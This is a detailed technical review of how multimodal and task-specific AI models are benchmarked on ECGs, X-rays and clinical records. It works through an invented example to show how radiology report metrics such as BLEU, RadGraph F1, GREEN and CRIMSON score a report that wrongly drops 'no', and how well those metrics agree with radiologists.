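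An ECG machine records voltages, often 500 times a second in 12 leads for ten seconds, and an ECG network can process those 60,000 numbers directly. A standard printout shows most leads for only 2.5 of the ten seconds. If an image of the printout is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 10 milliseconds. A heartbeat complex lasting 120 milliseconds, a common cut-off for abnormal conduction, is then about one pixel wider than one lasting 110.

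General models have done poorly on ECGs. In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 3 correctly classified 55% to 61% of 264 children's ECGs. Calling every ECG abnormal would have been correct for 54.5% of them. It is unclear from these scores whether the errors came from weak interpretation or from detail lost in the input.

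### Classifiers and general models on the same images

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) compares a convolutional network, Inception v3, with three general models on the same wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The network had been trained on X-rays of other patients from the same dataset, while the general models received only instructions.

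| Model | Fractures detected | Fracture-free patients cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, trained | 74.8% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 14.4% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% |

GPT-4o detected the most fractures because it reported one in most children, whether they had a fracture (427 of 500) or not (428 of 500). Ranking images by the models' stated confidence gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52, which is close to chance. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. The trained network reached an AUROC of 0.905 per patient.

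Fracture severity also affected the two kinds of model differently. The network detected 96% of displaced fractures, which are the easiest to see, and 72% of subtle buckle fractures. Claude detected only 24% of the displaced ones. But all three general models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models locate abnormalities on chest X-rays. They laid an eight-by-eight grid over each image, told the model which abnormality was present and asked which square showed it best. Averaged over nine abnormalities, GPT-5 chose a correct square 49.7% of the time, GPT-4o 39.1% and MedGemma, Google's medically trained model, 17.7%. Random choice would be correct 11.9% of the time. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, scored 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%.

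GPT-4o scored 92.3% at locating a widened central chest, compared with 89.6% for GPT-5 and 81.8% for the network. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 at locating enlarged hearts, for which GPT-4o consistently chose central squares. A high score for an organ that is always in the middle is weak evidence that a model has analysed the individual image.

The ten-point gap between GPT-5 and DenseNet121 is approximate. Gosai and colleagues took the scores for DenseNet121 and the radiologists from an earlier study, which counted a point inside the radiologists' outline as correct. GPT-5 had to choose a square at least half covered by the outline, and its images were shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. But DenseNet121 was also at a disadvantage, because it had been trained only to name abnormalities. The earlier study inferred its locations from the image regions that most affected its output. A network trained on outlines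 might have done better.

Newer general models can rank chest X-rays fairly well. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.859 for an enlarged heart, 0.836 for fluid in the lungs and 0.883 for fluid around them. Yet its yes-or-no answers detected only 4.3% of the cases of fluid in the lungs. Lowering the alert threshold would detect far more, so comparing models on yes-or-no answers alone would badly underrate GPT-5.4. The study tested only three general models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 now matches trained classifiers.

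*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) compares GPT-5's 52.8% accuracy at identifying cancer on mammograms with 82.3% for Mammo-CLIP, a specialist model whose score it took from published work. Both figures come from the EMBED dataset, but possibly from different patients, so the true size of the roughly 30-point gap is uncertain.

### Does medical training help with images?

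Zhong and colleagues first posted their comparison of 18 models in June 2025. It covers 12 sets of images, from X-rays to skin photographs. Most of the "specialists" are models with extra medical training, such as MedGemma, rather than models built for one task. The study compares them with related general-purpose models, such as Gemma 3.

The diagnosis tests used contrastive models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. Such a model diagnoses without training examples by comparing the image with phrases like "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and picking the closer phrase. The question-answering tests used multimodal language models.

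Zhong and colleagues then adapted the models lightly. For diagnosis, they left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its image embeddings. For question answering, they trained small added matrices and the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. The table shows the general-purpose models' score minus the medical models' score, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions (accuracy) |
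|---|---|---|
| Neither adapted | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Only the general-purpose models adapted, familiar image types | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar image types | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

"Familiar" image types, such as X-rays and CT scans, were part of the medical models' medical training, while unfamiliar ones, such as laser scans of the retina, were not. Without adaptation, the medical models were clearly better only at answering questions. On unfamiliar images, medical training gave no advantage once both kinds of model had labelled examples, and it may have made performance slightly worse.

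The gain of 0.18 is harder to interpret because only the general-purpose models had learned from labelled examples of the task, so it partly reflects the value of labels. None of the three pooled comparisons adapts both kinds of model on familiar images, the test a hospital with labelled X-rays would most want.

Light adaptation can still use many labels. The official training set for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has 223,414 images. Adaptation raised the general-purpose models' average AUROC on CheXpert from 0.504 to 0.845, close to but still below that of the best unadapted medical model. The original training data for at least one medical model, MedCLIP, included CheXpert images, which may have helped it.

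Individual datasets can be too small to rank models, so the pooled estimates are more reliable. On PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, the best adapted general-purpose model scored 0.867 and the best adapted medical model scored 0.813, but the test set has only 56 images.

### Removing one input at a time

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports removal tests on difficult published cases. Each case combines a written history with several kinds of evidence, such as scans, microscope images and laboratory tables. The model chooses the final diagnosis from a list. The English part has 398 cases.

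When the researchers removed the history and examination findings, accuracy rose in all three small models. Lingshu, a medical model, improved from 36.9% to 44.0%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision from 38.7% to 42.2%. Qwen2.5-VL gained only half a percentage point, or two cases. The shorter prompt might explain the gains, so Chen and colleagues also replaced the history with random text of the same length. Lingshu still reached 41.7%, which suggests that the content of the history had made the model rely less on the images. The three models have about 7 billion parameters each, and the researchers did not repeat this test on the larger models.

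GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 75.1% when experts' written findings replaced the images, slightly above the 72.1% average of senior physicians on the same cases. Poor image interpretation probably explains much of that gain, but perhaps not all of it, because an expert who describes a scan also selects what matters, which gives the model a further hint. Replacing an image with a task-specific model's findings is still a practical way to combine the two kinds of model.

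Chen and colleagues also measured how much removing an input shifts a model's probabilities, even when its final choice stays the same:

S = ½ Σ P × log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × log(Q/M)

P is the probability of each answer with all the inputs, Q is its probability after an input is removed, and M is the average of P and Q. With base-2 logarithms, S runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. For the man with pneumonia, removing the X-ray moves the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, so S is 0.004. Removing the history moves them to 0.35 and 0.65, so S is 0.25. In *MEDSYN*, removing microscope images usually shifted the small models' answers less than removing an expert's description of the same images.

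Newer models differ in how much they benefit from images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) compared models' exam scores with and without the images. GPT-5.1 did not score significantly higher with them, and the Claude models scored modestly higher. Gemini 3 Pro read images better than its predecessor. A high score on questions with images can therefore come mainly from the text.

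### Coded records and notes together

*ClinicRealm* also tested whether models predict better from two kinds of record than from one. For the same 200 MIMIC-IV patients, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 either the coded records, the discharge summaries, or both in one prompt. They also trained a fusion model, which uses a separate encoder to convert each kind of record into a list of numbers and makes one prediction from both lists. The fusion model for predicting death used AdaCare and GatorTron as its encoders.

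| AUROC | Coded records | Discharge summary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, GPT-5 | 0.813 | 0.976 | 0.920 |
| Death, trained models | 0.943 | – | 0.956 |
| Readmission, GPT-5 | 0.657 | 0.863 | 0.738 |
| Readmission, trained models | 0.825 | – | 0.822 |

The fusion scores are the best results from four ways of combining the lists. For both outcomes, GPT-5 scored lower with both inputs than with the summary alone. Zhu and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that more input is always better, and argue that simply joining the two inputs can dilute the strongest signals.

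For death, however, the discharge summaries were the strongest input partly because they reveal the outcome. The drop from 0.976 to 0.920 suggests that GPT-5 made less use of the summaries when it also received a long list of measurements. That would be a weakness, since a model that weighs its inputs well should do no worse with both than with the summary alone. But the drop is not evidence that laboratory values or vital signs would harm a forecast made early in the stay. To test that, researchers would have to combine first-day notes with first-day measurements.

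The drop in AUROC for predicting death may also be due to chance. Only 17 of the patients died, and if the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the difference of 0.056 is about 1.9 standard errors. The fusion model's lead of 0.036 over GPT-5 with both inputs is about 1.3 standard errors. The drop for readmission is much larger, so it is better evidence that the extra data made GPT-5's predictions worse, although that test may also leak information about the outcome if it includes patients who died in hospital.

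Prompt length is another possible cause. Zhu and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, and coded records alone can take several thousand. If the limit cut off the end of the combined prompt, GPT-5 received only part of the summary. Their tests of input order count somewhat against this explanation, because the list of measurements worked best when it came before the summary, the order in which truncation would have removed the most summary text.

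Adding the summary barely changed the trained models' scores. The fusion model beat AdaCare by 0.013 at predicting death and trailed the LSTM by 0.003 at predicting readmission. GatorTron's 512-token limit may have excluded both useful details and much of the leaked information.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* when they trained a classifier on a frozen general model. They turned coded records into text, ran it through MedGemma-27B, and trained one simple layer to sort 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions into seven diagnosis groups. Accuracy was 85.1% from coded records, 87.7% from discharge notes and 88.9% from both. The gain over notes alone was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but adding the records did not appear to reduce accuracy. Unlike GPT-5 in *ClinicRealm*, the added layer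 could learn from labelled patients how much weight to give each part of the input.

Liu and colleagues found no directly comparable outside baseline for the combined input. The closest earlier system has no public code, and its description doesn't fully specify which laboratory and drug variables it used. Other systems predict different outcomes, such as death, or are trained differently. Rebuilding any of these systems for the same patients and diagnosis groups would have required the researchers to make so many choices that a poor score might have resulted from those choices rather than from the original design.

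So they retrained three text classifiers on the same combined text. The best, LAAT, and a logistic regression on weighted word counts both reached 88.7%, practically level with the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma. MedGemma had an advantage only when rare and common diagnoses counted equally, with an average F1 of 0.845 against 0.762. Without these baselines, a reader might have credited the large model with accuracy that a model using word counts could also reach.

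On MIMIC-III, accuracy was 68.5% with coded records alone, 66.3% with notes alone and 74.2% with both. Part of the gain from combining them may come from the roughly 8% of admissions that had no usable note text, which left the notes-only model without input.

Rerunning the same model changed one conclusion about whether adding coded records to notes helps. Liu and colleagues also used a more lenient measure that gives credit for certain related diagnoses. On this measure, notes plus coded records beat notes alone by 0.49 percentage points in the main run, which was not significant, and by 1.47 points in a separate run on different hardware, which was significant. They attribute the discrepancy to small numerical differences between the runs.

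## How is a generated report scored?

Researchers can check a risk prediction against what happened to the patient, but a radiology report has no single right answer. Two radiologists who agree about an X-ray may still write different reports. One may list every normal structure, while the other writes only that the lungs are clear. One may mention calcium in the aorta of a 75-year-old, while the other leaves it out because it is normal at that age.

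Most evaluations compare a generated report with one reference report. A correct statement can lower the score if the radiologist phrased it differently or left it out. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limitation. If the reference contains a mistake, a model that describes the image correctly also scores lower.

An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall, can be an emergency. A pleural effusion is fluid in the same space.

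| | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. |
| Report A | Heart size is normal. There is pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. |
| Report B | Cardiac silhouette not enlarged. No pneumothorax. A small amount of fluid in the left pleural space. |

Report A copies the reference but drops "no", which invents an emergency. Report B is correct in other words.

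### Word overlap

BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. *Beyond images*, a study of report generation, uses four versions, from single words (BLEU-1) up to runs of four (BLEU-4). The two-word version is

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. BP, a penalty for short reports, equals e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate's length c is below the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

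The reference has 12 words and report A has 11. All 11 of report A's words and 9 of its 10 word pairs occur in the reference, and BP is 0.91, so it scores 0.87. In report B, 5 of the 16 words and 2 of the 15 word pairs match, so it scores 0.20.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the usual score is 2L/(r + c). Report A gets 22/23, or 0.96, and report B gets 10/28, or 0.36.

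Both metrics give "no" the same weight as "is". *RadSight* (2026) rejects them for this reason, and because they penalise synonyms, such as "cardiomegaly" for "enlarged heart". BERTScore reduces the synonym problem by comparing word embeddings. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that BERTScore can still give a high score to a plausible but false statement.

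### Agreement on findings

CheXbert is a text classifier that labels a report for 14 categories, such as pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Researchers run it on both reports and compare the positive labels:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of findings positive in both reports, FP the number positive only in the generated one, and FN the number positive only in the reference. The reference here has one positive finding, the effusion. Report A has the effusion and a pneumothorax, so its F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. Report B scores 1 if CheXbert labels fluid in the pleural space as an effusion.

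This ranks the two reports correctly, but the labels leave out much of a report's content. An effusion reported on the wrong side still counts as a match, and a made-up pneumothorax lowers the score no more than a made-up minor finding.

Papers also compute the score differently. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, another review, notes that some use all 14 labels and others only five common ones. Some pool all the labels (micro-averaging), so common findings affect the score most, and others give each finding equal weight (macro-averaging). The treatment of uncertain labels also varies. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) counts them as not positive, unlike *RTEX*. It also gives a score of 1 to the 12 pairs of reports in which neither report had a positive finding.

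The classifier may work less well on another hospital's reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the Janus-Pro-CXR paper, found that CheXbert's performance varied on its data, so it added a second labeller built with DeepSeek.

RadGraph F1 covers more than a fixed list of findings. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how software turns each report into a graph, with body parts and observations as nodes and relations, such as an effusion's location, as links. RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one measuring how many nodes match in both text and type, and the other doing the same for links.

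Annotating the example by hand gives the reference report eight nodes, including "pneumothorax" with the type "absent". Report A matches seven of them and every link, so it scores about 0.94. Report B scores about 0.3 because "fluid" and "effusion" don't match as text, which leaves it with four matching nodes and at most one matching link. This metric was designed to measure clinical content, but it also gives the dangerous report the higher score.

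*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues that even a faithful report scores well below 1, because the extraction software reaches an F1 of only 0.73 to 0.82 against human annotation. This holds only for reports worded differently from the reference, since an exact copy scores 1 because the software makes the same mistakes on both texts.

### Composite scores

RadCliQ combines several metrics to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. Its first version was a linear regression:

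predicted errors = 1.64 − 0.56 × BLEU − 0.53 × RadGraph F1

Both inputs to the first version of RadCliQ are expressed in standard deviations from their average. This version would predict fewer errors for report A than for report B, because report A scores higher on both inputs. Later versions also use BERTScore and the similarity between CheXbert's representations of the two reports. A lower RadCliQ is better, so leaderboards often show its reciprocal. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* reports that the metrics tested in the study behind RadCliQ did not reliably identify clinical errors.

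RaTEScore handles synonyms better in principle. It extracts medical terms from both reports, converts each into an embedding, and matches it with the most similar term in the other report. It gives some types of term more weight and applies a penalty if only one term in a matched pair is negated. The final score combines the matches in both directions. *RaTEScore* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.54 with radiologists' ratings of single sentences, higher than for the other metrics it tested.

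### Error counts by a language model

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to list the differences between two reports. Its training examples were GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of reports. It counts the findings that match and six types of error:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
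- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The score is 0 if nothing matches. Report A has two matches and one significant error, so it scores 0.67. Report B has three matches and no errors, so it scores 1.

GREEN gives a fatal omission the same weight as any other significant error. Matching normal findings can also keep the score high despite an omission. If a report copies eight normal statements but misses a lung tumour, and the model counts each statement as a match, the score is 8/9, or 0.89.

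Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, address both problems. They use GPT-5.2 to compare the reports, ignore normal findings, and weight each abnormality by its importance for a patient of that age with those symptoms. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a finding that affects treatment but isn't urgent has 0.5, a minor finding 0.25 and an expected one 0. Leaving out partial credit for details such as a wrong location, the score is

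S = (C − E) / W

C is the weight of the correct findings, E the weight of the invented ones and W the weight of all findings in the reference. If S is negative, the score becomes −(E − C)/(1 + E − C), which keeps it above −1. With a weight of 0.5 for the effusion and 1 for the pneumothorax, report A scores −0.33, lower than the 0 that a report calling everything normal would get.

| Metric | Report A, drops "no" | Report B, other words |
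|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.94 | About 0.3 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The last three rows assume that the software interprets every sentence correctly.

### Do the metrics agree with radiologists?

Metrics are usually tested on ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 MIMIC-CXR examinations. The candidates were real reports from other patients, chosen because they scored highest on one of four metrics. Studies report agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of report pairs that a metric and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.63 means they agree on the order of about 82% of pairs.

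*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the metrics again on a new set of 208 examinations with three candidate reports each. In this table, a positive number means that higher-scoring reports had fewer errors.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors (Ostmeier and colleagues) | New set, significant errors (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.04 |
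| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| CheXbert F1 | – | −0.07 |

Every metric did far worse on the new set. Among those shown, only GREEN and RadCliQ had a statistically significant correlation in the right direction, and CheXbert F1 had one in the wrong direction. One likely reason is that the radiologists marked only a little over 450 significant errors in 624 reports, so many of the reports must have had none and were hard to rank. BLEU did better when Xu and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same examination. Its tau was then 0.15, and GREEN's was 0.20.

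The ReXVal figure for RadCliQ is also somewhat inflated, because its developers fitted the metric to ReXVal reports. In *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023), RadCliQ's rank correlation on a different set of reports was 0.33 for all errors and 0.19 for significant ones.

GREEN's lead over RadGraph F1 on ReXVal is uncertain. Ostmeier and colleagues call it significant, but their text gives 0.47 for RadGraph F1 while their table gives 0.57, and with the table's figure the 95% intervals overlap. A simple count of the errors GREEN's model found had a tau of 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists, so the list of errors may be more useful for judging accuracy than the score derived from it.

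CRIMSON and GREEN did about equally well when Baharoon and colleagues calculated tau separately for the four groups of ReXVal candidates. CRIMSON ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 and GREEN from 0.62 to 0.70. A count of errors weighted by severity did better, at 0.77 to 0.80. RadCliQ reached only 0.12 to 0.35, although Ostmeier and colleagues had found 0.61 on the same reports. The two teams used different software and counted different errors, and composite scores are hard to reproduce.

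Baharoon and colleagues found that CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 of their own test cases, while GREEN did so in 10 and BLEU in 4. These cases illustrate the principles that CRIMSON's developers built into it, so they are weak evidence that it is better in general. The criterion for a correct ranking was also strict. If radiologists considered two reports equivalent, a metric had to score them within 0.01 of each other, which is difficult for any metric based on similarity.

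### Two scores on the same dataset

Even with the same metric, papers that use the same dataset often test different things. These choices differ most often:

- *Sections.* Some researchers score only the findings section, and others add the impression, the radiologist's short conclusion. A model that generates only findings will miss whatever appears only in the impression.
- *Views.* MIMIC-CXR has about 1.7 images per examination. Some models accept one frontal image, while others accept every view, including side views that can show fluid hidden behind the heart or diaphragm.
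- *Earlier scans.* Reference reports often contain phrases such as "unchanged since yesterday". A model without the earlier scan can only guess at these, and two of GREEN's six error types concern such comparisons.
- *Text cleaning.* Researchers may remove punctuation, capitals or rare words before scoring. Counting each full stop as a word raises report B's BLEU-2 from 0.20 to 0.26, although the report is the same.
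- *Test split.* MIMIC-CXR has an official test set, with 2,347 examinations that have findings, but not every paper uses it. CheXpert Plus, a collection from Stanford, has none, so researchers use its validation set. Zhang and colleagues found 62 examinations with findings there, and Xu and colleagues found 74.

A difference of 0.02 between two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

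### The advantage of house style

Developers usually train a report generator to predict the next word in a hospital's reports. The model learns what an effusion looks like, and it also learns how that hospital's radiologists describe a normal heart, which absent findings they list, and in what order. When the test reports come from the same hospital, matching their style raises the score even if the model misses the abnormality.

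Suppose a model returns the same text for every patient: "Heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." Against the reference above, this text scores 0.78 on BLEU-2, almost four times the score of the correct report B, even though it omits the only abnormality.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a dataset generally did best on that dataset's test set. Their results include two versions of the generator MoERad, one trained on IU X-ray, a collection from Indiana University, and the other on MIMIC-CXR.

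| Model | IU X-ray, BLEU | IU X-ray, GREEN | MIMIC-CXR, BLEU | MIMIC-CXR, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad-IU | 0.277 | 0.665 | 0.064 | 0.174 |
| MoERad-MIMIC | 0.171 | 0.584 | 0.163 | 0.240 |

Each version did better on its own hospital's reports. The advantage was much larger in BLEU (62% on IU X-ray and 155% on MIMIC-CXR) than in GREEN (14% and 38%). The two scales aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this difference if much of the advantage came from wording. The rest may come from familiar patients and equipment.

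A prompted general model has no such training. It may use different terms, add headings or recommend a follow-up scan, and each extra word lowers BLEU. In Zhang and colleagues' results on 10,000 examinations from many hospitals, GPT-4V, an early general model that could process images, ranked 23rd of 24 models by BLEU but 10th by GREEN. But it ranked only 22nd by FineRadScore, another metric that uses a language model, so style may not be the only reason for its low BLEU.

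Researchers can reduce the penalty by including a few of the hospital's reports in the prompt. If BLEU then rises but the number of clinical errors stays the same, the improvement is in style. They can also have a separate program rewrite every model's report in one standard format before scoring, as long as they check that the rewriting doesn't change the meaning.

### ReXrank

ReXrank is a public leaderboard that tests report generators under the same conditions. Developers first test their model on MIMIC-CXR with a published scoring program. They then submit the model, and the organisers run it on ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 examinations from 67 US sites. Because the reports are private, developers can't train or tune a model on them. The leaderboard also marks which models were trained on each public dataset, so readers can see where training may have given a model an advantage.

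Zhang and colleagues describe a competition on ReXrank that ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and compared 24 models. They scored only the findings section and used eight metrics because no single metric is reliable. The eight metrics are not independent. On IU X-ray, BERTScore and the reciprocal of RadCliQ had a correlation of 0.90, partly because RadCliQ includes BERTScore. The correlation between GREEN and FineRadScore was only 0.59.

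*FineRadScore* (2024) has a language model correct a report line by line and rate how serious each correction is. The competition's tables rank models by the reciprocal of this score. On MIMIC-CXR, 23 of the 24 models scored between 0.341 and 0.365, so a change in the third decimal place can move a model several ranks.

ReXrank doesn't compare all models on equal terms. The organisers did not consistently supply earlier scans, which puts models designed to use them at a disadvantage. In 2025, researchers released a related public collection, ReXGradient-160K. Newer models may have trained on it, which could give them an advantage on the private set too.

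### Blinded reading by radiologists

Radiologists can recognise a correct report even when the wording is unfamiliar, so their judgement is the standard for testing the metrics. The main designs for these tests differ in what the radiologists see and what they have to decide.

In ReXVal, radiologists compared each candidate report with the reference, so any mistake in the reference affected the error count. Baharoon and colleagues also used a reference, but asked three radiologists to rate each report from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent).

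Ostmeier and colleagues instead showed two radiologists 100 pairs of generated reports, each with its X-ray, and asked which report they preferred. They excluded pairs on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN matched the radiologists' choice on 62% of the remaining pairs, with a 95% interval of 49% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Judging by the width of that interval, only about half of the pairs remained, so the radiologists agreed little more often than two people choosing at random. Both reports in each pair came from a simple captioning model, and choosing between two poor reports may be hard.

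*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* uses a stronger design. Two radiologists checked the original findings and the generated reports for 97 examinations against the images, using the same criteria for both. Of these designs, only this one can show whether a model makes more mistakes than the radiologist who wrote the original.

Blinding prevents readers from favouring human or machine reports. In the Janus-Pro-CXR study, five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience assessed 300 cases without being told which report came from the model. But readers may soon learn to tell the reports apart by style, for example if the hospital's are terse and the model's are long. Researchers can use one layout for all reports and shuffle their order. To check whether the blinding failed, they can ask readers at the end to guess the source of each report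 and see whether most guesses are right.

Readers also disagree about individual errors. In ReXVal, two radiologists' counts of significant errors differed by an average of 0.83 per report. A study with one reader can't separate a report's quality from that reader's habits, and readers from the hospital that supplied the reports may prefer its house style, which BLEU also scores higher. Using several readers from different hospitals would reduce both problems, but their time is expensive, so most reader studies cover at most a few hundred examinations, while automatic metrics cover thousands.

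## Which models write better radiology reports?

Task-specific models trained on many images and their reports usually write better radiology reports than general-purpose models that receive only instructions. Part of their lead on automatic scores comes from matching the wording of the reference report, but expert readers have also preferred the task-specific models' reports in blinded comparisons.

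### The first general medical models

In 2023, Google introduced Med-PaLM M, one model for many medical tasks, from answering exam questions to describing X-rays. Its developers compared its scores with those other teams had published for specialist models. The only baseline they ran themselves was PaLM-E, the general model they had started from. They also asked clinicians to compare reports for 246 chest X-rays, and the clinicians preferred Med-PaLM M's report to the radiologist's in up to 40.5% of cases.

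Google asked radiologists whether each report generated by Med-Gemini, the 2024 successor to Med-PaLM M, was at least as good as the original. In one collection of chest X-rays, they said yes for 57% of normal cases and 43% of abnormal ones. In a second collection, they said yes for 96% and 65%. These percentages include ties, so they don't show that Med-Gemini was better than Med-PaLM M.

Later papers often list such models next to specialists. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives RadGraph F1 scores on MIMIC-CXR for Med-PaLM M, for Microsoft's specialist generators MAIRA-1 and MAIRA-2, and for Google's own MedGemma. Readers can't use these scores to rank the models. Google ran only MedGemma and copied the other scores from earlier papers, which it warns may have left out different examinations. MedGemma also had to write both the findings and the impression, while the other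 three wrote only the findings. The two versions of Med-PaLM M are easier to compare because both scores come from one paper. Increasing the model's size from 12 billion to 84 billion parameters raised its score only from 25.2% to 26.7%.

### General and medical models on the same X-rays

Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests newer general models on the same MIMIC-CXR task as MedGemma. Scores are in percent, and the label column shows the average F1 for recognising five conditions in MIMIC-CXR images, checked against radiologists' labels.

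| Model | Exam questions (MedQA) | Labels | Reports (RadGraph F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1, 4 billion parameters | 64.4 | 88.9 | 21.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion | 69.1 | 89.5 | 27.2 |
| MedGemma 1, 27 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3 | 88.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1 | 85.0 | 20.8 |

MedGemma 1.5 wrote the highest-scoring reports even though both Gemini models had far more medical knowledge. But the label scores suggest that the report scores exaggerate the difference in image interpretation. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the five conditions slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, yet its report score of 7.4 was only about a third as high. Flash probably wrote its reports in a form that the metric could not match with the reference.

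MedGemma had two other advantages. It had trained on other reports from the same hospital, and Google tuned its prompts by hand on the training and validation data. The result shows that a small model can learn to write the reports this hospital expects, but not how many clinical errors each model made.

*Lingshu* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares many models on three collections of chest X-ray reports. The Lingshu model is the team's own medical model, built by training the general model Qwen2.5-VL on medical images and text. The table's second column gives average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions, most of them about images. The later columns give 100 divided by the RadCliQ score, so higher is better.

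| Model | Questions | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu, 7 billion parameters | 61.8 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 108.1 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 54.8 | 62.9 | 46.6 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 57.3 | 55.1 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 59.4 | 47.2 | 39.4 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1 | 59.4 | 44.0 | 91.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 43.3 | 72.1 |

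Both InternVL3 models answered more questions correctly than MedGemma but wrote lower-scoring reports on all three collections. Xu and colleagues conclude that question benchmarks are a poor guide to real medical work. One likely reason is that a question specifies what to look for and often lists the possible answers. To write a report, the model has to find the abnormalities without that guidance and select which ones to mention.

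The researchers count InternVL3 as a general model, although its developers trained it on a large amount of medical data. Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee good reports. Not all general models were weak, since Gemini 2.5 Flash beat MedGemma on IU X-ray.

On IU X-ray, Lingshu led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 18% on the RadCliQ measure but by only 4% on RaTEScore, which accepts synonyms. On MIMIC-CXR, the leads were 16% and 4%. As with the MoERad generators, the larger lead on the measure that depends more on wording suggests that part of the advantage was style. The 32-billion-parameter Lingshu also scored slightly below the smaller version on MIMIC-CXR, which Xu and colleagues attribute to larger models writing more elaborate and varied descriptions.

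### Choosing a different model for each X-ray

All these scores are averages over many examinations. In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) asked how much is lost when every patient's report comes from the model with the best average score. They ran 19 report generators on 156 X-rays from Open-I, the source of the IU X-ray collection, and checked which did best on each image.

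| Generator or method | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-8B | 16.33 | 55.06 |
| CheXpert Plus model, trained on two hospitals' data | 16.10 | 57.05 |
| Qwen3-VL, three sizes | 10.62–12.32 | 50.65–51.72 |
| MAIRA-2 | 9.56 | 45.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-OneVision | 8.03–9.37 | 46.31–48.78 |
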